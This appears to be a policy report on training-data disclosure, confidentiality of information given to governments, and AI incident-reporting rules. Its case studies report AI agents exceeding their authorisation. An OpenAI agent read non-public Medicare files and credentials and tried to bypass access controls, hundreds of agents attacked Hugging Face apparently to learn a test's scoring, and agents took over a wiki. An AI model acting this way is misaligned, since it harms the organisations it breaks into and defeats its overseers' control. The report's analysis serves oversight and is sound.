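A pirated book collection the size of Books3 could go unnamed in a frontier model's training data summary. The EU requires a developer to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the text the developer used from public datasets. A free collection of 200,000 e-books from a public website, at about 130,000 tokens a book, comes to 26 billion tokens. If a developer trained on 4 trillion tokens from public datasets, including this collection, the collection would make up 0.65% of them and would not have to be named. The developer would have to name it only if the total were less than about 870 billion tokens.

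| Reader | What the developer discloses | What the reader could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public | "Smaller public datasets, including English-language books, some under copyright" | The developer trained on books, but a novelist cannot tell whether hers was among them |
| A regulator, in confidence | The collection's name, size, web address, download date and filters | The summary was entitled to omit the name; the website was or was not a known pirate library; the download did or did not follow the copyright policy |
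| A court, under a protective order | The list of files, the files themselves, download logs and staff messages | Which registered books the developer copied, when, which models it trained on them, and whether staff knew the copies were pirated |

A protective order is a court order that restricts who may read one side's evidence and what they may use it for. Often, only the other side's lawyers and experts may see the most sensitive records. The novelist's lawyer might therefore find her book on the list but not be allowed to show her the list. The lawyer could still use it to prove that the developer copied the book, though a judge would have to decide whether the copying was fair use.

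### Whether a confidential tier would be enough

Developers could reasonably offer to give regulators the full list of sources and the public only a summary. This would keep the list from rivals and let officials catch a false summary or a breach of the copyright policy. If officials penalised developers for using pirate libraries, rights holders would benefit even without seeing the list.

A file that only officials can read would not answer copyright holders' complaint, because they would still not know that anyone had copied their work. They could not sue, and they could not negotiate well either, since a publisher asking for payment needs to know how much of its catalogue a developer has used. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, the British government regards transparency about inputs as a precondition for both enforcement and a working licensing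 market.

A confidential tier could work if rights holders could ask whether their works were in the training data. A rights holder would submit the title, a copy of the work and proof of ownership, and the regulator or an independent body would search the developer's records and answer yes or no. The rights holder could use a positive answer in court, where a protective order would cover the rest of the developer's records. Requiring proof of ownership would make it hard for a rival to reconstruct the dataset by asking about millions of titles.

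Such a service would need a new legal mandate in the EU, where the AI Office does not check individual works. It would also miss some copying, because web pages often contain extracts and altered copies without a title, so a "no" should not prevent a lawsuit. Developers would face more claims, including some over copying that courts later find lawful. This is hard to avoid, because the owners' complaint is that they do not know enough to bring a claim.

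## Terms on confidentiality, permitted use and liability

When a developer gives a US federal agency a list of its training sources, the list normally becomes a government record, and anyone can request a copy. Public-records laws let agencies refuse most requests for business secrets, but these laws do not specify which other officials may read the list, how long the agency may keep it, or whether a prosecutor may use it. The developer has to look for those rules in other statutes or negotiate them before it sends the list.

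### Public-records requests in the United States

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. FOIA does not define a trade secret, and courts have used two definitions, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. Which definition a court uses seldom matters for AI developers, because their test results and training plans would probably count as confidential commercial information anyway.

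Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Expands Application of Exemption for Business Data Under FOIA* (2019) explains that, for 45 years, agencies could generally withhold companies' business data only if its release would cause "substantial competitive harm". In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington relaxed this test for information that companies had volunteered, but kept it for reports they had to file.

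In June 2019, the Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

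The Court left open whether the assurance is essential. Under Justice Department guidance it is not currently required, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019), and the firm's page *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several courts have since taken the same view. A developer should still ask for a written assurance. The developer's position is weakest when an agency has told companies in advance that it will publish what they send.

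How the developer handles the information also matters under this test. A red-teaming report that only a few employees can read probably qualifies, but any part that the company has copied into a public system card does not. Because the test doesn't require harm, an agency can withhold a report whose release would embarrass the company without helping its rivals. However, a 2016 amendment to FOIA lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Judges disagree about how much this requirement adds, and some treat the loss of confidentiality as harm in itself.

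Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold records but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids federal employees from disclosing companies' secrets without legal authority. Agencies also normally warn a company before releasing its records, which gives the company time to object or sue.

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, so an agency cannot guarantee that a committee will never see a developer's report. This may matter more when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want it to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

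### State laws and the European Union

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public-records law: summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports, and employees' reports to the authorities. This keeps the documents from the public but not from the attorney general, who can sue the developer.

A state's general public-records rules govern the disclosure of other documents, such as a letter explaining a missed deadline. In New York and Illinois, those rules protect commercial information only if its release would cause competitive harm, the standard that the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records. An Illinois official might therefore have to release a letter that a federal agency could withhold. A developer that sends the same letter to both should explain to the state how a rival could use it.

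Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. These duties cover much of what an American developer has to negotiate at home. But Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from using a developer's documents to fine that developer, because the office collects them partly to enforce the Act.

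Europeans can also ask the Commission for documents. It may refuse to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, an override that Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act lacks. In principle, a European researcher could therefore argue that a developer's test results are too important to keep secret, although that argument would be hard to win during an investigation.

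### Keeping a trade secret after disclosure

A trade secret usually survives disclosure to someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. A 1978 amendment then gave companies notice that the agency could disclose some of their data. The Court held that Monsanto might be owed compensation for disclosure of trade secrets it had submitted under the guarantee, but not for disclosure of data it submitted after the amendment. A developer should therefore check what the law provides on the day it submits a document, because marking a document confidential does not override a statute that allows its disclosure.

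Within those limits, a developer can protect a secret by marking the pages that contain it, leaving it out of documents where it is not needed, obtaining a written promise of confidentiality and recording who received a copy. Marking every page is a mistake because officials then cannot tell from the markings which pages contain real secrets. If the secret leaks anyway, the developer may be able to sue the person responsible, but competitors who have read it will still know it.

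Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company that voluntarily shows its lawyers' advice to one agency can no longer withhold it from people suing the company. A developer reporting a safety failure should therefore describe the failure and the repair in one document and keep its lawyers' view of who was to blame in another. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 preserves trade secret protection and legal privilege when a company gives the government technical warnings under the Act, but it does not cover most safety reports.

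### The clauses an agreement needs

Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure when the government has access to covered models. The text in the Federal Register doesn't specify these requirements, and it doesn't mention deletion or notice of a leak. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that wants enforceable terms needs its own agreement, with at least the seven clauses below. The examples of what can go wrong are hypothetical.

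| Clause | What it should settle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which decisions officials may use the information for | An agency asks for security details to give advice, then uses them to choose a supplier |
| Onward sharing | Who else may receive it, and when the developer must consent | A contractor that also works for a rival reads the test results |
| Storage | Where the files stay, who can open them and who checks the access log | One break-in exposes several developers' weaknesses |
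| Staff with conflicts of interest | Which shareholdings and past jobs rule someone out, and how soon a tester may join a rival | A tester buys shares on the strength of an unpublished result |
| Deletion | When the agency must destroy its copies, including backups | A thief steals a report that nobody has needed for years |
| Notice of a leak | How many hours the agency has to warn the developer, and what it must reveal | The developer keeps relying on a defence that attackers have read about |
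| Use in enforcement | Which agencies may use the report as evidence, and for which offences | Lawyers tell the developer's engineers to write down as little as possible |

The clause on conflicts of interest is becoming more important. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes that two of the leading developers are reportedly preparing for some of the largest share offerings in history, and a trader who learned of a bad test result shortly before an offering could make a large profit. But strict rules could exclude many qualified testers, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer. Requiring them to disclose conflicts and excluding them from particular cases would rule out fewer of them than a ban on hiring.

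A clause requiring an agency to delete a developer's documents may conflict with federal records law, which generally bars agencies from destroying records except on an approved schedule. An agency also cannot lawfully delete a document to avoid a pending FOIA request. Letting officials read the most sensitive documents at the developer's office largely avoids both problems, because the agency then keeps only its own notes.

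### Antitrust limits on sharing between developers

Agreements between companies need a further limit because US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but a court may treat it as evidence of a secret agreement or find that the exchange itself reduced competition. Customers who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses.

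Suppose three developers meet to discuss a new jailbreak. Describing the jailbreak and its fix carries little antitrust risk. But if one developer adds that it will delay its next model until October and raise its prices, and the other two then do the same, a prosecutor could argue that the three had agreed to do so. A safety reason for the delay might help their defence, but it would not exempt the conversation from antitrust law.

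The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption covers technical warnings, but not price-fixing or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. Results from biological tests would usually fall outside the exemption, though exchanging them is still lawful if it doesn't restrain trade.

The Frontier Model Forum designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law. The exchange permits companies to use shared information to generate synthetic data for training away a known safety gap, so the information may reach a rival's training team as well as its security staff. A third party could reduce the antitrust risk by removing release dates, customer names and commercial plans from a warning before passing it on. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

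### When a developer will volunteer a report

A developer that is not required to report will weigh what it gains from reporting against what it could lose. Suppose, for example, that it volunteers a report only if the benefit to itself exceeds the chance of misuse, such as a leak to a rival or use in a lawsuit, multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose also that the benefit is $1 million, perhaps because the government will help repair a flaw, and that the loss is $40 million.

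- If the chance of misuse is 5%, the expected loss is $2 million, and the developer keeps quiet.
- If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $400,000, and it sends the report.

The developer is indifferent between sending the report and withholding it when the chance of misuse is 2.5%, which makes the expected loss $1 million. An agreement can change its decision by making misuse less likely or less costly. If a rule against using the report in court reduced the loss from $40 million to $10 million, the developer would send the report even at a 5% chance of misuse, because the expected loss would be only $500,000.

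The developer's calculation leaves out the benefit to the public, so a developer that expects to lose more than it gains will withhold even a warning that would save hospitals $100 million. A government could require the report and fine companies that withhold it. At a 5% chance of misuse, the expected fine would have to exceed $1 million to change the decision. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the state caught every company that withheld a report. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation would be enough if the state caught more than a third of repeat violators. Real companies also care about their reputations and cannot estimate these chances so precisely, but the example suggests why a small fine may achieve less than a credible promise about how officials will use the report.

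### Limited-use protection and its abuse

Limited-use protection stops a recipient from using information for any purpose other than the one it was shared for. Under the 2015 Act, for example, governments may not use the warnings they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities, including by bringing an enforcement action, although the warnings can inform new cybersecurity rules. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, though the Forum represents the companies that would receive the protection.

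Limits on how shared information may be used can also protect wrongdoers. A developer that has knowingly released a dangerous model might send its most damaging records to a protected office, then argue that nobody may use them. Victims could lose the evidence they need for compensation, and officials who know about the misconduct could be unable to act on it.

The most important remedy is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. If a developer reported that it had switched off a safeguard, prosecutors could not use the report, but they could still question employees and demand the original logs. Congress took this approach in 2002 for companies that volunteer information about critical infrastructure. The law bars direct use in civil lawsuits of information that companies submit in good faith, but lets agencies and litigants use information they obtain independently.

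In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. A similar system for AI could protect developers that report promptly and fix the problem, but exclude deliberate violations, false reports and incidents that the authorities already know about. NASA also removes names before passing the reports on, but this would do less to conceal the identity of a frontier AI developer because there are so few of them.

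A bill in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Its findings could not be the basis for civil or criminal liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Witnesses might well be franker with such a board than with a prosecutor. But the board could also protect a reckless company if injured people could not use the logs and testimony behind the findings.

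### The lawsuit over the US testing framework

Officials can also use confidentiality to keep their own decisions from the public. On 7 August 2026, the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies for the framework for testing unreleased models under Executive Order 14409. It also requested the names of participants, the terms of participation, and the legal authority for the framework and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. On 1 September, it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury Department, and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology.

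In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out cannot find out why. It also asked the court to act quickly, because developers release new models so often that the information could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and has not earned the public's trust. The White House replied that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI*.

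The first records arrived by mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reported that there were 132 pages and that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of a few people involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

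The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, withheld all of them in full, and claimed that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
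| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, the only record cited for legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying approved trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The government justifies its use of Exemption 4 by saying that it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. Companies normally keep such lists private, so the *Argus Leader* test may well protect the names. The test gives much less reason to withhold the government's criteria for approving partners, because those criteria did not come from a company.

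The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what an official told reporters on 3 August: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." Officials may have classified the framework later, or only part of it may be secret. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the 2015 Act, which protects technical warnings that companies share. A framework written by officials does not obviously fit that description. A judge can read the records in private to decide whether the exemptions apply, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November.

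The earliest message in the index about approved partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently telling companies which partners they had cleared before they had finished the rules for clearing them. This is also in some tension with the White House's claim in July that the government does not approve AI releases, although approving early users is not quite the same as approving a public release.

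### What the government could publish

Protect Democracy does not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold that decides which models are covered. Much of the rest would be of little use to an attacker or a rival developer. The government could publish:

- the stages of a review, the time limit for each and the agencies involved;
- the standard access agreement, including its rules on storage, conflicts of interest and deletion;
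- the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and how a rejected organisation can appeal;
- the legal authority for the programme;
- yearly totals of models reviewed, the average length of a review, and how often officials asked for a delay or a repair.

Publishing the standard agreement would also help the companies that, according to Semafor, may stay out of the programme because they know too little about it. Officials could keep test questions, unfixed flaws and customers' commercial details in a separate annex, which would make it easier to release the rest.

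Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. Protect Democracy wants participants' identities disclosed, and outsiders cannot check for favouritism without them. But an early list could show attackers which banks and hospitals do not yet have access to the model to help them find flaws. The government could publish the partners' sectors at once and their names a few months after the model's public release, with exceptions for organisations that would still be at risk. A developer that considers its customer list commercially sensitive would lose some secrecy, but that seems fair when the government has helped decide who is on the list.

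Safety findings can often be published after a similar delay. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents. Protect Democracy cites these reports as evidence that prompt disclosure helps safety research. The reports make it hard to argue that a useful account of a serious failure must always stay secret, but they don't establish that every government test result is safe to publish, because OpenAI could choose what to release about its own systems.

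## Reporting an incident

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after the event, when its investigators had worked out much of what happened. Developers must report an incident to an authority much sooner, often before anyone is sure of the cause, but only if it meets a definition in the rules. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 did not meet these definitions or were borderline cases, so the developers largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

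### From detection to closure

The EU's Code of Practice sets out the fullest reporting procedure, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It has five steps:

1. The developer detects the event, through its own monitoring or because an employee, a user or the victim raises the alarm. Signatories also promise to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.
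2. It decides whether the event meets a legal definition. Several rules may apply at once, each with its own clock, so the developer should record who learned what and when.
3. It notifies the authority. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and anything it recommends that officials do.
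4. It updates the authority at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.
5. It closes the case with a final report, due within 60 days of adopting measures to repair the harm, where possible, and reduce the risk. This report adds the root cause. The developer keeps its records for at least five years.

In November 2025, the European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). California's form requires much less. It covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the copy of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack. A developer may amend its report later but does not have to.

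Detection can be the slowest step, because the evidence may be in old logs that nobody has read. In autumn 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The European Commission is also concerned that companies may overwrite or lose early signs of an incident before they know it has happened, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

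The decision in the second step is hard for outsiders to check. California's form requires a developer to explain why an event qualifies, but a developer that decides an event does not qualify sends nothing, so officials never see its reasoning.

### Definitions and deadlines

China's rules in the table are the Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025.

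| Rule | Events that count | When the clock starts | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | To the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days respectively | Every four weeks, then a final report |
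| California SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The developer discovers the incident | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional amendment |
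| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same list as California | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | To the new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | The office may add rules |
| China's incident measures | Network incidents graded "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | The network's operator discovers or learns of the incident | Within 1 hour for critical infrastructure and 4 hours for most other operators | Final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident |

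The two American definitions leave out some events that most people would call serious. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a developer's most capable model, and the developer would have no duty to report it under SB 53 until someone was injured or killed. The EU Code allows five days to report the same theft.

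All four deadlines run from when someone learns of the incident, not from when it happens. California's statute counts its 15 days from discovery, although a State Assembly analysis describes the limit as 15 days from the incident. New York's trigger could be disputed. Governor Hochul's office summarised it as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred, which might allow a company to investigate before the 72 hours begin. A careful developer would start counting once it had reasonable grounds to believe that an incident had occurred.

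China's measures require the operator of the affected network to report an incident. If an American model broke into the network of a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital might have to report it within hours, while the model's developer would have no duty to report under these measures. A Chinese AI company would have to report a serious intrusion into its own systems, but the measures have no specific rule for a model that attacks someone else's systems.

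### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research task about government spending on medicines. The model opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

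| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, before dawn (18 June in California) | The agent opens non-public files on the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 55 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily check | 85 |
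| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 98 |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes its own account | 102 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 110 |

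For up to 55 of the 84 days between the access and the email, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the access. For at least the last 29, the company knew and did not tell Australia. OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs.

Services Australia's security centre works around the clock, but staff opened the public inbox once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted the agency could manage the inbox better and said it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' products, OpenAI prefers to use security email addresses of this kind. Emailing such an address suits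 a researcher who has found a flaw without exploiting it, but OpenAI's model had used this flaw to read files.

The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. In the email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it said the model had retrieved some, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. Both times, it said it had found no access to individual patients' records.

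Australian officials also judged the incident too early. When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had retrieved internal configuration data from two of those sites and had tried unsuccessfully to bypass access controls on the third.

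### Whether any law required notice

Probably no law required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Australia's main reporting laws put the duty on the organisation whose systems or data are at risk. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that suffers a data breach must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely, but nobody has reported that the agent opened personal records. Under critical-infrastructure law, operators must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to report that its own software has broken into someone else's system. The government has asked for advice on whether the access was an offence, which is a separate question.

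SB 53 covers OpenAI. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed it as the only publicly known large frontier developer. But the access caused no injuries or catastrophe, so the only remaining category of reportable incident is the one for models that deceive their developer. The published accounts describe an agent getting around the portal's blocks, not OpenAI's monitoring. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

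The EU Code comes closest to requiring a report, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it. If it applied, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by 17 August, five days after the latest date it could have learned of the access. However, Marles called the impact relatively minor, so the breach may not have been "serious", and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents of this kind. A report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office, with no guarantee that anyone would forward it to the Australian government.

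If California's 15-day deadline had applied, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made it due by 15 August. None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 55 days, because they all start when the developer learns of the incident. A law could shorten that period only by requiring developers to monitor their agents during training and testing, and to review the logs within a set time.

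### What OpenAI told the committee

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney. The hearing made no formal findings, but he conceded most of the case against the company. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

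OpenAI promised that in future it would notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. It is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had found no further Australian cases, and Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found none involving Australian government websites. The committee could not independently check either statement. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

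### Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure

In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. OpenAI took a week to make the connection, compared with up to 55 days in the Medicare case. Having someone outside OpenAI already looking for the attacker probably helped a great deal.

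If the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, the five-day reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, and the report was due by 25 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to the authorities, not the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. American officials had to look into the attack afterwards. Fifteen states demanded that evidence be kept, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation.

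METR's analysis, published with OpenAI's own report on 26 August, added that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Other developers can use a finding like this to look for the same behaviour in their own tests, but California's four-item form would be unlikely to elicit it.

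Anthropic itself announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By contrast, Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack on it, and the prime minister was the first to announce the Medicare breach. Anthropic's announcement was still late for the earliest victim, which may have gone up to four months without being told. It was also incomplete, because Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. The order in which Anthropic told the victims, officials and the public is less clear, and the public account relies mainly on the company's own review.

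Such delays are common. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed their models' misbehavior months after it happened.

### Early notices and accurate ones

A company that reports too early may alarm a victim over nothing or blame the wrong model. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a finished investigation. That objection is fair against a rule that demands the root cause within days, but the EU Code leaves the root cause for later reports and lets a developer record that it does not yet know something. China's measures also let an operator send the basic facts first and add the cause later.

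Taking longer over a report does not reliably make it better, which weakens the case for delay. OpenAI took at least 29 days to produce the Medicare notice and still got the credentials wrong. With a provisional notice of one paragraph, Services Australia could have changed the exposed credentials, closed the flaw and preserved the relevant logs during that time.

A good rule would require developers to send a short notice, marked as provisional, within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident. The notice would identify the affected system, the date and a person to call, and a fuller account could follow in two or three weeks. The 72 hours should start when the developer's security staff record the suspicion, because waiting until lawyers or executives were satisfied would let a slow internal debate extend the deadline. Developers would also need assurance that an honest mistake in a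 first notice would not count against them. The Commission has already said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Near misses

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report a near miss only if it seems connected to an incident that did happen. California's law doesn't require developers to report near misses.

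In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it. OpenAI's leaders knew about this for weeks before Reuters reported it in September. The company said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, and not as a security incident. The Next Web found that the episode did not fit cleanly into any of the EU Code's categories, so OpenAI may well have broken no rule. An official assessing how well the company controlled its agents would still have wanted to know about it, particularly before July.

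OpenAI responded with a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including many that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case.

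The scheme is therefore least definite about the most serious cases. The reason is that a public account can expose a victim before it has repaired its systems, but this does not justify delay in telling the victim. None of the six reports OpenAI released with the framework covered the Medicare breach, which it had disclosed to Services Australia only six days earlier.

Kolt and colleagues want governments to receive reports of near misses, while the Forum would leave such reports to voluntary channels. Experience in 2026 favours Kolt and colleagues' approach. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

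The Forum fears that compulsory reports would overwhelm officials, but whether they would depends on how the law defines an incident. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. If an official spent two days on each of 100 notices, they would take 200 days, a little under one person's working year. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and a duty to report every odd output would be unmanageable. Lawmakers could limit the duty to cases in which a model acted without permission on a system outside the company, or defeated a control meant to contain it. Developers could list these cases in the quarterly summaries that the states already require, along with the number of runs they had searched. OpenAI cautions that its six reports do not show how often its models misbehave, and a regulator would need the number of runs to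 calculate a rate.

### Whom to tell first

OpenAI's agents had visited websites belonging to the Australian government and two state governments. Without a national contact, a developer in California has to find the right person at each agency, and OpenAI ended up emailing a tip-off inbox. The email took nine days to reach the officials who coordinate Australia's response to cyber incidents. A single national office staffed around the clock could have called Services Australia within minutes and asked the other agencies to check their logs.

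If only one office receives incident reports, the response stalls when that office fails to act. Sending the same notice to several bodies guards against this, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI should make sure more parts of government hear. But each recipient may assume that another is in charge, and filling in several different forms leaves a developer less time to deal with the emergency. The EU will have some duplication. Besides the Code's reports to the AI Office, the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify authorities in the country where the incident occurred, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. California can reduce duplication because its emergency office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one exists.

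The sensible compromise is for the developer to notify one national office that must act on the notice, and to send a copy to the affected organisation's security team. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires that copy. Both have the developer tell an authority, and leave the authority or the developer to decide whether to tell the organisation whose systems the model broke into.

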